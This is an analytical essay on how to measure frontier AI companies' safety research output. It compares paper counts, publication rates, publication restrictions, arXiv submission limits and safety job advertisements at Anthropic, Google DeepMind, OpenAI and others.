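Anthropic ranks first only because of 2025, when it published more than twice as many papers as either Google DeepMind or OpenAI. DeepMind published the most in 2023, and OpenAI led by one paper in 2024. Excluding 2025, DeepMind has 31 papers, Anthropic 26 and OpenAI 19. The numbers for any one year are so small that a few projects finishing in January instead of December could change the order.

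A zero means the institute found no research that fits its definition, not that the company does no safety work. Z.ai has a zero, although it told the institute it has a product-safety team of "10+". The definition makes an even bigger difference for Alibaba. In a much broader count for 2019–2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory found 125 safety articles from Alibaba and 124 from Meta, while the institute found 4 and 9, respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic are near the top of the institute's table but not among the observatory's top ten companies.

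The institute took most of the entries on its list up to July 2025 from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. It then added later papers and did its own search for xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies. Different people therefore judged different companies and periods, and they may not have used quite the same standard for which papers to include.

In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, a post on LessWrong, Stein-Perlman called the choice of what to include in the original list "somewhat inconsistent and definitely unclear". The list also mostly ignores collaborations between companies and outside researchers, an omission Stein-Perlman called "pretty bad". This could matter a lot for Google DeepMind, whose researchers worked on far more of the safety papers in the three-conference dataset than they led.

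Stein-Perlman had planned to ask safety researchers to score each paper, so that people could compare the quality of the companies' research as well as the amount, but dropped the plan because scorers seemed too hard to find. Stein-Perlman also thought that a small company deserves more credit than a large one for the same amount of research, but found the companies' sizes too hard to measure. The institute's table doesn't adjust for research quality or company size.

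People who compile lists by hand also tend to look first at organisations they already know. A reader noticed this in an earlier list, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The list included AugMix but not another paper from the same year by the same first author, which had four times as many citations. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind. This bias probably has little effect on a comparison between Anthropic and DeepMind, since safety researchers watch both closely, but it could lower the count for a company like Alibaba.

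### How a coding error hid a quarter of the papers

Stein-Perlman built partly on an older count, now useful mainly as history. Delaney, Guest and Williams collected papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that the companies would do anyway.

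A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author named one of them as an employer. It also had to help with developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. To find papers, Delaney and colleagues read through the three websites and ran a program that searched the preprint server arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. They then sorted the papers into eleven categories, using a language model to check their choices:

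| Category | Papers | Share of the safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
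| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

These percentages, such as the 24% for interpretability, are shares of the 80 safety papers. The study didn't count the companies' other research, so we can't tell from it whether safety was 5% or 50% of everything they published. The total of 80 includes research on human feedback, whose status as safety research is disputed. If it is counted as capabilities research instead, the total falls to 49.

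The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counted 61 papers. An error in the code had excluded some papers from the preprint server. The correction in September 2024 raised the total by 31% and the number of categories with at least one paper from eight to nine. A year later, the study's web page still gave the old figures. Anyone who compared the 61 on that page with a later count would see growth that was partly due to the correction.

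The error did less damage to the study's conclusions. The same three areas appear in both versions as likely to progress slowly without outside support: model organisms, the safety of interacting AI systems, and safety by design. Broad findings about neglected topics can hold despite a large error in the total because they rest on big differences between categories. Comparisons between companies are more vulnerable because the fault affected papers from the preprint server. A company that lists all its research on its own website would have lost fewer papers from the count than one that doesn't.

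The corrected count also had gaps. In a LessWrong discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that the dataset missed about half of it. One of the study's authors replied that both searches had missed most of these papers because their titles lacked the chosen terms and the company's website didn't link to them. The author declined to add them by hand because doing so for only one company would make the count inconsistent.

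This decision is reasonable because a fixed rule makes the count repeatable, but it doesn't make the count fair, since companies maintain their websites differently. The same discussion covered Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", collections of short notes on interpretability, which the study included because Anthropic called them papers on its website. The author accepted that DeepMind might have a stricter standard for what it calls a paper, but preferred to let each company decide. Both choices make DeepMind's output look smaller next to Anthropic's.

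These problems can carry over into later work that reused the data. Stein-Perlman started partly from this dataset, and the Future of Life Institute started from Stein-Perlman's. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used the original dataset's records for Anthropic and OpenAI. If several of these counts agree about a company, they may simply be missing the same papers.

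### Safety's share of the companies' papers

To calculate what share of a company's papers are about safety, researchers must also count its other papers. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most were in the OpenAlex catalogue, but it had no papers from Anthropic, so the team collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from their websites.

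To find the safety papers, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk", "testing" and "evaluation". About half of the papers contained at least one. They then used an OpenAI model to screen these, which removed around two-thirds and left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. This category covers products in use as well as models in the laboratory, and includes bias, privacy and AI policy.

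Of these papers, 383 had an author from one of the companies and 795 had one from the universities. The companies had another 2,157 papers on generative AI, so safety papers made up 15% of their total of 2,540. The table containing these figures labels the 2,157 "All Generative AI", although that number excludes the safety papers. Taking the label literally would mean dividing 383 by 2,157, which gives 18%.

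If each paper's credit goes to institutions in proportion to their authors, the companies' safety share is about 17% (255 of 1,527) and the universities' is 12% (438 of 3,578). By this measure, the companies devote a larger part of their published research to safety than the universities do. The same method gives these totals for all generative AI research, not just safety:

| | Papers | Citations per paper | Total citations |
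|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 11,973 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8,127 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 22 | 78,858 |

Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, published about fifteen times as much as OpenAI or Anthropic. It also published more safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities, which averaged 73 each. DeepMind therefore published at least 73 such papers, more than the table lists in total for either OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's numbers are probably too low because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website.

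Ranking by citations instead of number of papers changes the order. Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the universities. Even after accounting for the type of safety research, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

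Citations show how much other researchers use a paper, but they are a poor guide to safety effort. One very popular paper can outweigh years of work. The dataset appears to be missing OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding that one paper would raise OpenAI's citation total by almost three-quarters. A company's papers may also attract citations because its products are famous.

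### Whether each company's share is rising or falling

The totals above cover more than five years, so they can't show whether a company's priorities have changed. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) follows three companies over time. Finke's program collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash used only the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its probability of being about safety rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's results.

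Anthropic's safety share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal to OpenAI. Finke had expected Anthropic to come first, with OpenAI and DeepMind tied behind it, which is the order people in AI safety generally assume.

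Finke acknowledges that the three companies' items are not really comparable. OpenAI's blog supplied about 6 items a year, Anthropic's about 17 and DeepMind's index about 78. A post on a company's main blog is partly publicity, while an index of papers is closer to a full record of what the company's researchers wrote. Finke therefore thinks DeepMind's safety share is the best guide of the three to how researchers spend their time. But DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers that share. Strauss and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting only generative AI research.

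The most serious objection is that Finke's program did not search Anthropic's separate alignment blog. The reader who noticed this used Anthropic's model Claude to compile a list of 15 missing posts. One announced a fellowship programme, but most were research, such as "Subliminal Learning" and "Inoculation Prompting". Finke agreed that a second version of the analysis would need to include the blog, and published the model's classifications so that others could check them.

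A few missing posts could change the result considerably. Suppose 30 of the 86 Anthropic items, or 35%, were about safety. Adding 15 safety posts would raise the share to 45 of 101, or 45%. The posts on the reader's list date from 2024 and 2025, so including them would raise the end of the curve much more than the beginning, and the fall might shrink or disappear. Even a complete collection would need a classifier that reads more than titles, because titles such as "Subliminal Learning" give little indication of the subject.

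The Future of Life Institute counted 20 Anthropic papers on extreme risks in 2025, up from 7 in 2023, even though the company's safety share fell in Finke's analysis. Both results can be correct if Anthropic's other posts increased even faster. Finke suggests that the people who work on products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may simply have become more vocal. DeepMind's safety share rose slightly in Finke's analysis, while its papers on extreme risks fell from 13 to 9. For both companies, safety research appears to be growing by one measure and shrinking by the other.

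### More alignment and testing, less ethics

Strauss and colleagues sorted the 1,178 papers in their study into eight topics and found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models. The companies' research on ethics and bias declined, and such work now comes mainly from universities. The companies published little on AI policy or on how products behave in use, and almost nothing on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

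The team also searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical settings, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' contained any of these terms. The gap was wider for some subjects. With credit for each paper divided among its authors, the universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8.

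Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own products. They also blame a school of thought that puts the danger of a future AI catastrophe ahead of present harms. The incentive is real, but the counting rules also contribute to the pattern. The team excluded system cards, the reports on safety tests that companies release with new models. A company can also study how people use its products without writing a paper. The study therefore establishes only that the companies publish little research on everyday risks, which is a problem for outsiders even if employees study those risks in private.

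An earlier study found the same weakness in ethics across a much larger group of companies. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) examined company research on responsible AI, meaning the ethical and social implications of AI. It covered all the peer-reviewed papers, almost 680,000, published from 2010 to 2022 by 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent. Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published at least one paper on responsible AI.

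Ahmed and colleagues then compared the 100 companies that published the most AI research with 100 leading universities. Responsible-AI papers made up a smaller share of the companies' AI research than of the universities', although IBM, Google and Microsoft published at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from three leading responsible-AI conferences had an author from industry, and ten had an author from Google.

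The difference between companies and universities is fairly reliable, because three separate classifiers found it: a model trained on conference papers, a keyword search and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The keyword search found too many papers, including one about "fairness" in dividing up a wireless network, but showed the same overall pattern. This agreement is more reassuring than the trained model's 92.4% accuracy on a sample of 500 papers, since responsible AI papers are so rare that a model could score well while finding almost none of them.

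This appears to conflict with Strauss and colleagues' finding that safety was a larger share of research at companies than at universities, probably mainly because the two studies use different definitions. Alignment and model testing, where the companies are strongest, count fully as safety and reliability but only partly overlap with responsible AI. Strauss and colleagues also chose five leading companies, while Ahmed and colleagues included a hundred, many of which do not mainly develop AI. Ahmed and colleagues' study is also limited evidence about today's frontier companies, because its data end in 2022 and it excludes the preprints and website posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their work.

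### How a scorecard uses the papers

Paper counts can also affect a company's overall safety grade. The Future of Life Institute treats published safety research as one of four indicators in a category called existential safety, which covers preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The other three are the company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for outside safety researchers. Existential safety is one of six categories, which together contain 37 indicators.

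The institute gives a panel of seven experts the counts and a link to the list of papers, along with evidence on the other indicators, but it doesn't convert papers into points. Each expert gives every company a letter grade for the categories within their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. If every expert weighted the four indicators equally, published research would determine a quarter of one category, or about 4% of the overall grade.

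The grades for existential safety follow the counts only loosely. Anthropic, with 46 papers, and OpenAI, with 28, both received a D+, while Google DeepMind received a D with 40. Meta and Alibaba received an F, like the four companies with no papers. A company would therefore gain little by splitting its research into more papers, which is an advantage over a formula that rewards volume, but readers can't tell how much the papers contributed to any grade.

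Tracking support for outside researchers as a separate indicator partly makes up for the missing collaborations. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its staff mentor people on safety research, and in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research. Papers from such schemes may not be counted as the company's own, even though it spent money or staff time on them.

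### Which company rankings hold up

The studies differ in both what they counted and what they compared it with:

| Source | What it counted | Total for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Peer-reviewed papers on responsible AI, 2010–2022 | Each company's AI papers | Companies below universities on average, but IBM, Google and Microsoft comparable to elite ones |
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers on safe AI development, January 2022–July 2024 | None | 39% on human feedback, 24% on interpretability |
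| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, January 2020–March 2025 | 9,439 papers on generative AI | Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic by papers, behind them by citations |
| Finke | Posts and papers with titles about safety, up to 2025 | 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic, 233 from DeepMind | Share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind |
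| Future of Life Institute | 127 papers on extreme risks, January 2023–May 2026 | None | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba 4, others 0 |

Google DeepMind has published more safety papers than OpenAI in every count that allows a comparison, under both broad and narrow definitions. This lead may only reflect DeepMind's size, and it doesn't extend to citations or to safety's share of research. Anthropic's rank relative to either company is less certain. At the other end, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published fewer safety papers than Meta and Alibaba under both kinds of definition, but three of the four were founded only in 2023 and have had less time to publish.

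| Ranking by number of safety papers | Counts that support it | Counts that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind above OpenAI | Future of Life Institute, Strauss and colleagues, three-conference dataset, Emerging Technology Observatory (all of Google) | None over the full period, though OpenAI was one paper ahead in the institute's count for 2024 |
| Anthropic above Google DeepMind | Future of Life Institute | Strauss and colleagues, three-conference dataset |
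| Anthropic above OpenAI | Future of Life Institute | Three-conference dataset (51 papers against 74, counting any author) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic above Meta | Future of Life Institute | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| Meta and Alibaba above xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Future of Life Institute, Emerging Technology Observatory | None |

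## What do publication counts leave out?

All the rankings above depend on what the companies chose to release. The publication rate is the fraction of finished research of a given kind that a company makes public. It varies with the subject, the findings and the company's rules, and can change from one year to the next, so outsiders can't ignore it when they compare companies or kinds of research.

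### Why companies withhold safety research

Delaney and colleagues give four reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. The research could help competitors, foreign governments, or people who want to misuse AI, or writing it up might be too much trouble.

Attackers can learn what they have to defeat from a paper explaining how a model's safeguards work. Delaney and colleagues therefore think some robustness research is safer unpublished, while interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish. A company with ten people working on each would probably seem, from outside, to specialise in interpretability.

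Competition can also keep companies from publishing safety work. A training method that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, and a competitor can copy the method after reading about it. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about flaws in products they sell.

National security concerns can stop research as well as its publication. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused research on cryptography with AI at the demand of the US National Security Agency, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI и Anthropic приостановили исследования в области криптографии с ИИ* (2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the situation to a secret regulatory regime. Most counts of safety papers wouldn't include cryptography, but a government could make similar demands about tests of whether a model can break into computer systems. If such papers stopped appearing,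 an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had stopped the work or only stopped publishing it.

Publication counts probably leave out the least glamorous work, because writing it up takes time. A team that tests models before release may have to start on the next model as soon as it finishes the last, with no time to write up the results. Writing up experiments that found nothing, or tools that only work on the company's own systems, is also unlikely to be worth weeks of a researcher's time.

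### Why they publish it anyway

Delaney and colleagues also list three incentives for companies to do safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. These differ somewhat from incentives to publish it.

A company known for safety will probably find it easier to attract customers and talented staff. That is a reason to do safety research and also to publish it, because outsiders can't give a company credit for work they don't know about. Publishing for reputation favours research that the public finds interesting, such as a demonstration that a model can deceive its users, over a small improvement to a filter. Letting staff publish also helps with recruitment, since researchers who care about their standing in the field want their names on papers.

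Regulation is a weaker reason to publish. Delaney and colleagues mention rules that would require AI systems to explain important decisions, which could lead companies to do more interpretability research. But a company can often satisfy a regulator with a confidential document.

When safety research also improves a company's products, the company has more reason to do it and more reason to keep the results from its rivals.

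A company can also benefit when rivals use its safety methods. A serious accident at one company could lead governments to restrict all of them, so even a selfish company might want others to have a better test for dangerous behaviour. This argument is strongest for methods that make a rival's model safer without making it more competitive.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the company introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper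 that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge.

The restrictions reportedly affected papers that could expose weaknesses in products, and such weaknesses are a large part of what safety researchers look for. Researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* said DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A safety test comparing several companies' models could easily show both.

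DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The company thus confirmed the policy changes, but not the motive or severity that the scientists described. Finke also mentions second-hand that some safety researchers at DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

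An embargo can make a company's research output seem to fall and then recover. Suppose a company finishes ten sensitive papers a year at a steady pace and introduces a six-month embargo in January. It will publish five of them that year and ten in each later year. DeepMind published two fewer papers on extreme risks in 2025 than in 2024, but that difference is too small to attribute to the new rules.

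The rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have contributed. But the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public, so the rules may have played only a small part.

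In December 2025 WIRED, citing four sources, reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for threats to public safety. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

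Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, made an earlier complaint when he left in October 2024. He said it had become hard "to publish on all the topics that are important to me", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research they wanted to publish, according to Fortune (2024).

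Economic research rarely counts as safety research, so this dispute barely affects the totals in the previous section directly. But it suggests that whether a company publishes a study can depend on the findings as well as the subject. eWeek contrasts the reported caution about job losses with an OpenAI report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. If a company published only its reassuring safety results, its paper count could still be high.

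In 2026 the disputes spread to what outsiders may publish about the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI took a similar position days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but another person told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

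DeepMind employees in London have objected to agreements that forbid them to disparage the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the terms, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). The terms concern criticism, not research papers, and it is unclear whether Google could or would enforce them. They matter here because almost everything outsiders know about publication rules comes from current and former employees who were willing to talk.

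### How publication rates distort the safety share

The biggest problem with a company's published safety share is that companies release very little of their frontier capabilities research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and each finishes one paper a year. The company publishes half of the safety papers and 5% of the others:

| | Safety | Other | Safety share |
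|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Finished papers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Publication rate | 50% | 5% | |
| Published papers | 50 | 45 | 53% |

Someone who counted the company's papers would conclude that most of its research is about safety, when the true figure is a tenth. Every paper could be classified correctly and the result would still be wrong by a factor of five. The general formula is:

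published share = (true share × safety rate) / (true share × safety rate + (1 − true share) × other rate)

Here the true share is 0.1, and the publication rate is 0.5 for safety papers and 0.05 for other papers, so the published share is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045) = 0.53. For a given true share, the result depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If the company published 10% of its safety papers and 1% of the others, it would release 10 safety papers and 9 others, and the published share would still be 53%.

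Somebody who knew the ratio could work backwards:

true share = published share / (published share + ratio × (1 − published share))

Outsiders don't know the ratio, and the answer depends heavily on it. Strauss and colleagues' figures give a published safety share of 15% for five companies. Different ratios would imply very different true shares:

| Safety publication rate divided by other publication rate | True share if the published share is 15% |
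|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 2% |

The published share can also change when the company's priorities haven't. If the company in the example halved its publication rate for other research to 2.5% to protect trade secrets, its published safety share would rise from 53% to 69%. It would appear to care more about safety because it published less of its other research. The rising share that Finke found at OpenAI could come from more safety research or from more secrecy about other research, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which.

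Publication counts can make real changes look too small. If the company moved 100 people from capabilities to safety, safety's true share would double to 20%, but its share of publications would rise only from 53% to 71%.

A commenter on Finke's analysis argued that public papers can't really show how much effort companies put into safety. The commenter thought safety's share of the work on frontier language models is what matters, and companies publish little of that work. They publish unrelated science much more freely, and DeepMind does the most of it.

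Finke asked whether filtering out the unrelated research would be enough, or whether private data was needed. Finke had never worked at a frontier company but would have expected at least the successful results to be published, perhaps six months late. The commenter replied that, unfortunately, private data was needed. Frontier companies rarely share research that helps improve their best models, although this varies between companies, and many are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work.

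To add the commenter's point about DeepMind to the example, suppose a second company has the same 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, plus 200 scientists who work on subjects such as biology and publish 60% of their papers. Their 120 published papers would lower the safety share of publications from 53% to 23%. The first company would look more than twice as committed to safety, even though its safety and capabilities teams are the same size as the second's. Leaving out the science papers would make the companies comparable again, but the 53% would still be misleading for both.

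I think the commenter is right about the safety share, but the objection matters less for a plain count of safety papers, which doesn't depend on how much capabilities research a company releases. The share still has some use if a company publishes a larger fraction of its safety research than of its other research, because the published share is then an upper limit on the true share. A published share of 5% would mean that at most 5% of the company's research is on safety, as long as the papers represent similar amounts of work.

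### Safety work that never becomes a paper

Companies publish some of their safety work in the reports they release with new models, such as system cards. The counts by Strauss and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute exclude these reports, so a large team could spend most of its year on the tests in three system cards and add nothing to either count.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset also leaves out research that companies share publicly but not as papers, such as in blog posts. Anthropic's alignment blog, for example, has posts on the findings from a pilot alignment evaluation with OpenAI, on an open-source copy of a model built for practising safety audits, and on data for testing whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Other researchers can use the model and data directly, which may be more valuable to them than another paper.

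Safeguards leave even less of a public record. An engineer who builds a filter to block requests for help with weapons produces software that runs on every conversation, and the company has good reasons not to explain how it works. Most security staff also do work that the company has good reasons to keep private. Suppose one company has 40 safety researchers and 10 safeguards engineers, and another has 10 researchers and 40 engineers. If each researcher publishes one paper every two years and the engineers publish nothing, the first company will publish 20 papers a year and the second will publish 5, although both have 50 safety staff.

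Adding system cards and blog posts to the total would help only a little, because someone would have to decide how many papers a 200-page system card should count as. Listing them separately is probably better.

### How much effort one paper represents

Publication counts give a short paper that took one researcher a month the same weight as a paper that took twenty people a year. Finke considers this equal treatment of posts and papers the biggest fault of the analysis, and suggests weighting them by number of authors or some other estimate of effort.

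If ten people from one company write a paper, the fractional counting described earlier gives the company one point, while author weighting gives it ten. Author weighting comes closer to measuring staff time, but it assumes that everyone listed contributed equally and for the same length of time. It also gives more points to companies that add names freely.

Differences in the effort each paper takes affect the safety share in the same way as differences in publication rates. Suppose a safety paper in the original example takes two person-years and any other paper takes four. The company's researchers then finish 50 safety papers and 225 others each year, and publish 25 and about 11 of them. The published safety share rises from 53% to 69%, with no change in staff or publication rules. If safety papers took more work than others, the share would fall.

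Counting papers by outside fellows can make a company's safety effort look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose an employee spends half a year supervising five fellows, each of whom writes a paper with the employee as last author. If one employee among the authors is enough for the company to get credit, it gets five papers for half a year of staff time and whatever it paid the fellows. If only the first author counts and the fellows name a university or a training programme as their employer, it gets none. Papers with academic co-authors raise the same problem.

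### Capabilities work with a safety label

Some of the research that companies call safety work also makes their models more capable, as work on human feedback does. If 10 of the company's 45 published capabilities papers in the original example were labeled as safety, the published safety share would rise from 53% to 63%. No one would have to lie, because a paper on making a model follow instructions more reliably could go in either category.

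If a company's internal reviewers approve safety papers more readily than capabilities papers, that could encourage researchers to label borderline papers as safety research. But the label wouldn't help a paper get past a reviewer who looks mainly at commercial value. There is little direct evidence on how often companies mislabel their research, so it is hard to know whether mislabeled papers are a small or large share of the total.

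One partial check is to put borderline papers in their own category and calculate the safety share with and without them. Readers should know if a company's rank depends on whether human-feedback papers count as safety work.

### AI-written papers and the new limit on preprints

AI tools have made papers much easier to produce, so a rising count may no longer mean that people are doing more research. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly number took eight years to double, then two years to double again. Submissions to the server's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years (Avasthi 2026).

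Some of the growth in publication counts is padding. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope", dense papers written by AI, and "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. Splitting studies inflates the number of safety papers, but it may not change their share of all papers much if capabilities researchers do it equally often.

Some of the growth does reflect more research, though. Avasthi argues that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. A safety team that doubles its papers this way is doing more research, but not necessarily spending more staff time. It may be using more compute, which is also part of safety effort. Paper counts from before and after these tools spread are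 therefore hard to compare, even if every paper is good.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting submissions across all subjects to two papers per person per calendar month, with at most three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation. Rejected papers also count towards it, according to Avasthi.

The limit is unlikely to stop a frontier company from publishing. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. A company with 100 safety researchers could submit 2,400 papers a year, far more than any frontier company publishes on safety. The limit could be a nuisance for a team in which one person uploads everything, but a second person could submit some of the papers.

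Researchers who work alone, or in small groups that publish a lot, have fewer people to divide submissions among. They may combine short papers, wait until the next month or post their work elsewhere. Each would reduce the number of papers on arXiv in late 2026 without reducing the research behind them. Since large companies can avoid the submission limit more easily, their share of safety papers on arXiv could rise even if they publish no more than before.

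Several other rule changes over the previous year may have a similar effect. Gault reports that arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January 2026, and announced one-year bans in May for researchers who submit low-quality AI-written work. Position papers include many arguments about how to make AI safe, which may now appear only on blogs. The endorsement rule could delay fellows publishing for the first time. An arXiv count from 2024 to 2027 would span all of these changes. The simplest way to check for their effects is to count the papers on the companies' own websites over the same period.

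## What do job advertisements reveal about safety hiring?

A company can keep its research private, but it usually has to advertise a job to attract applicants. Careers pages are therefore one of the few regular sources of information about the work frontier companies want done. They list open roles, the jobs a company is advertising on a given date, but one advertisement may lead to no hires, one or many.

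### How to count safety vacancies

A researcher can track safety hiring by copying a company's careers page, removing duplicates, and calculating the share of open roles that involve safety work. Repeating this some months later with the same rules shows whether the share has changed. Companies delete old advertisements, so studying past hiring requires an archive, such as Epoch AI's daily record of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings.

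Duplicate listings appear mainly because companies advertise one job in several cities. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives four locations for an Anthropic job investigating nuclear misuse: remote, San Francisco, New York and Washington. On other job sites, one copy of Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) gives only Washington and another gives only San Francisco. Anyone who combined listings from several sites could count this job more than once. The job-tracking site jobswithgpt warns that its data may double-count roles for similar reasons.

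Merging every advertisement with the same title would remove real sales vacancies and make the safety share look too high. A sales job in Tokyo and one in Munich are probably two jobs even if their titles match, while a safety job open to people in four cities may be only one. It is better to merge only advertisements with the same text and the same reference number on the company's own site.

Reposted jobs are harder to identify. In March 2026 journalists reported that Anthropic was looking for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. A copy of Anthropic's advertisement, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), is dated 28 April. This could be the same vacancy, still open after six weeks, or a second job with the same title.

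### Titles that hide the work

Sorting roles by title is quick, but it misses safety jobs that don't have "safety" in their titles. The chemical-weapons job has "policy" in its title instead, although the person hired will help decide how Anthropic's models handle dangerous information about chemicals. OpenAI's "head of preparedness" is responsible for managing the risks of its most capable models. A "research engineer" might work on either safety or capabilities.

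Reading the full advertisement helps, but a simple keyword search of the text can misclassify many jobs. Anthropic's advertisements for the nuclear and chemical-weapons jobs both begin with the same description of the company, including its wish for AI to be "safe and beneficial". If its other advertisements begin this way too, a search for "safe" would count accounting jobs as safety jobs. The search should therefore skip the standard company description.

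Jobs labelled "safeguards" are especially hard to classify. The analyst who investigates nuclear misuse is on Anthropic's safeguards team, enforces the company's usage policy and needs a background in trust and safety. Many people would count this as safety work because it could help prevent a nuclear attack, but a tally that leaves out trust and safety staff would exclude it.

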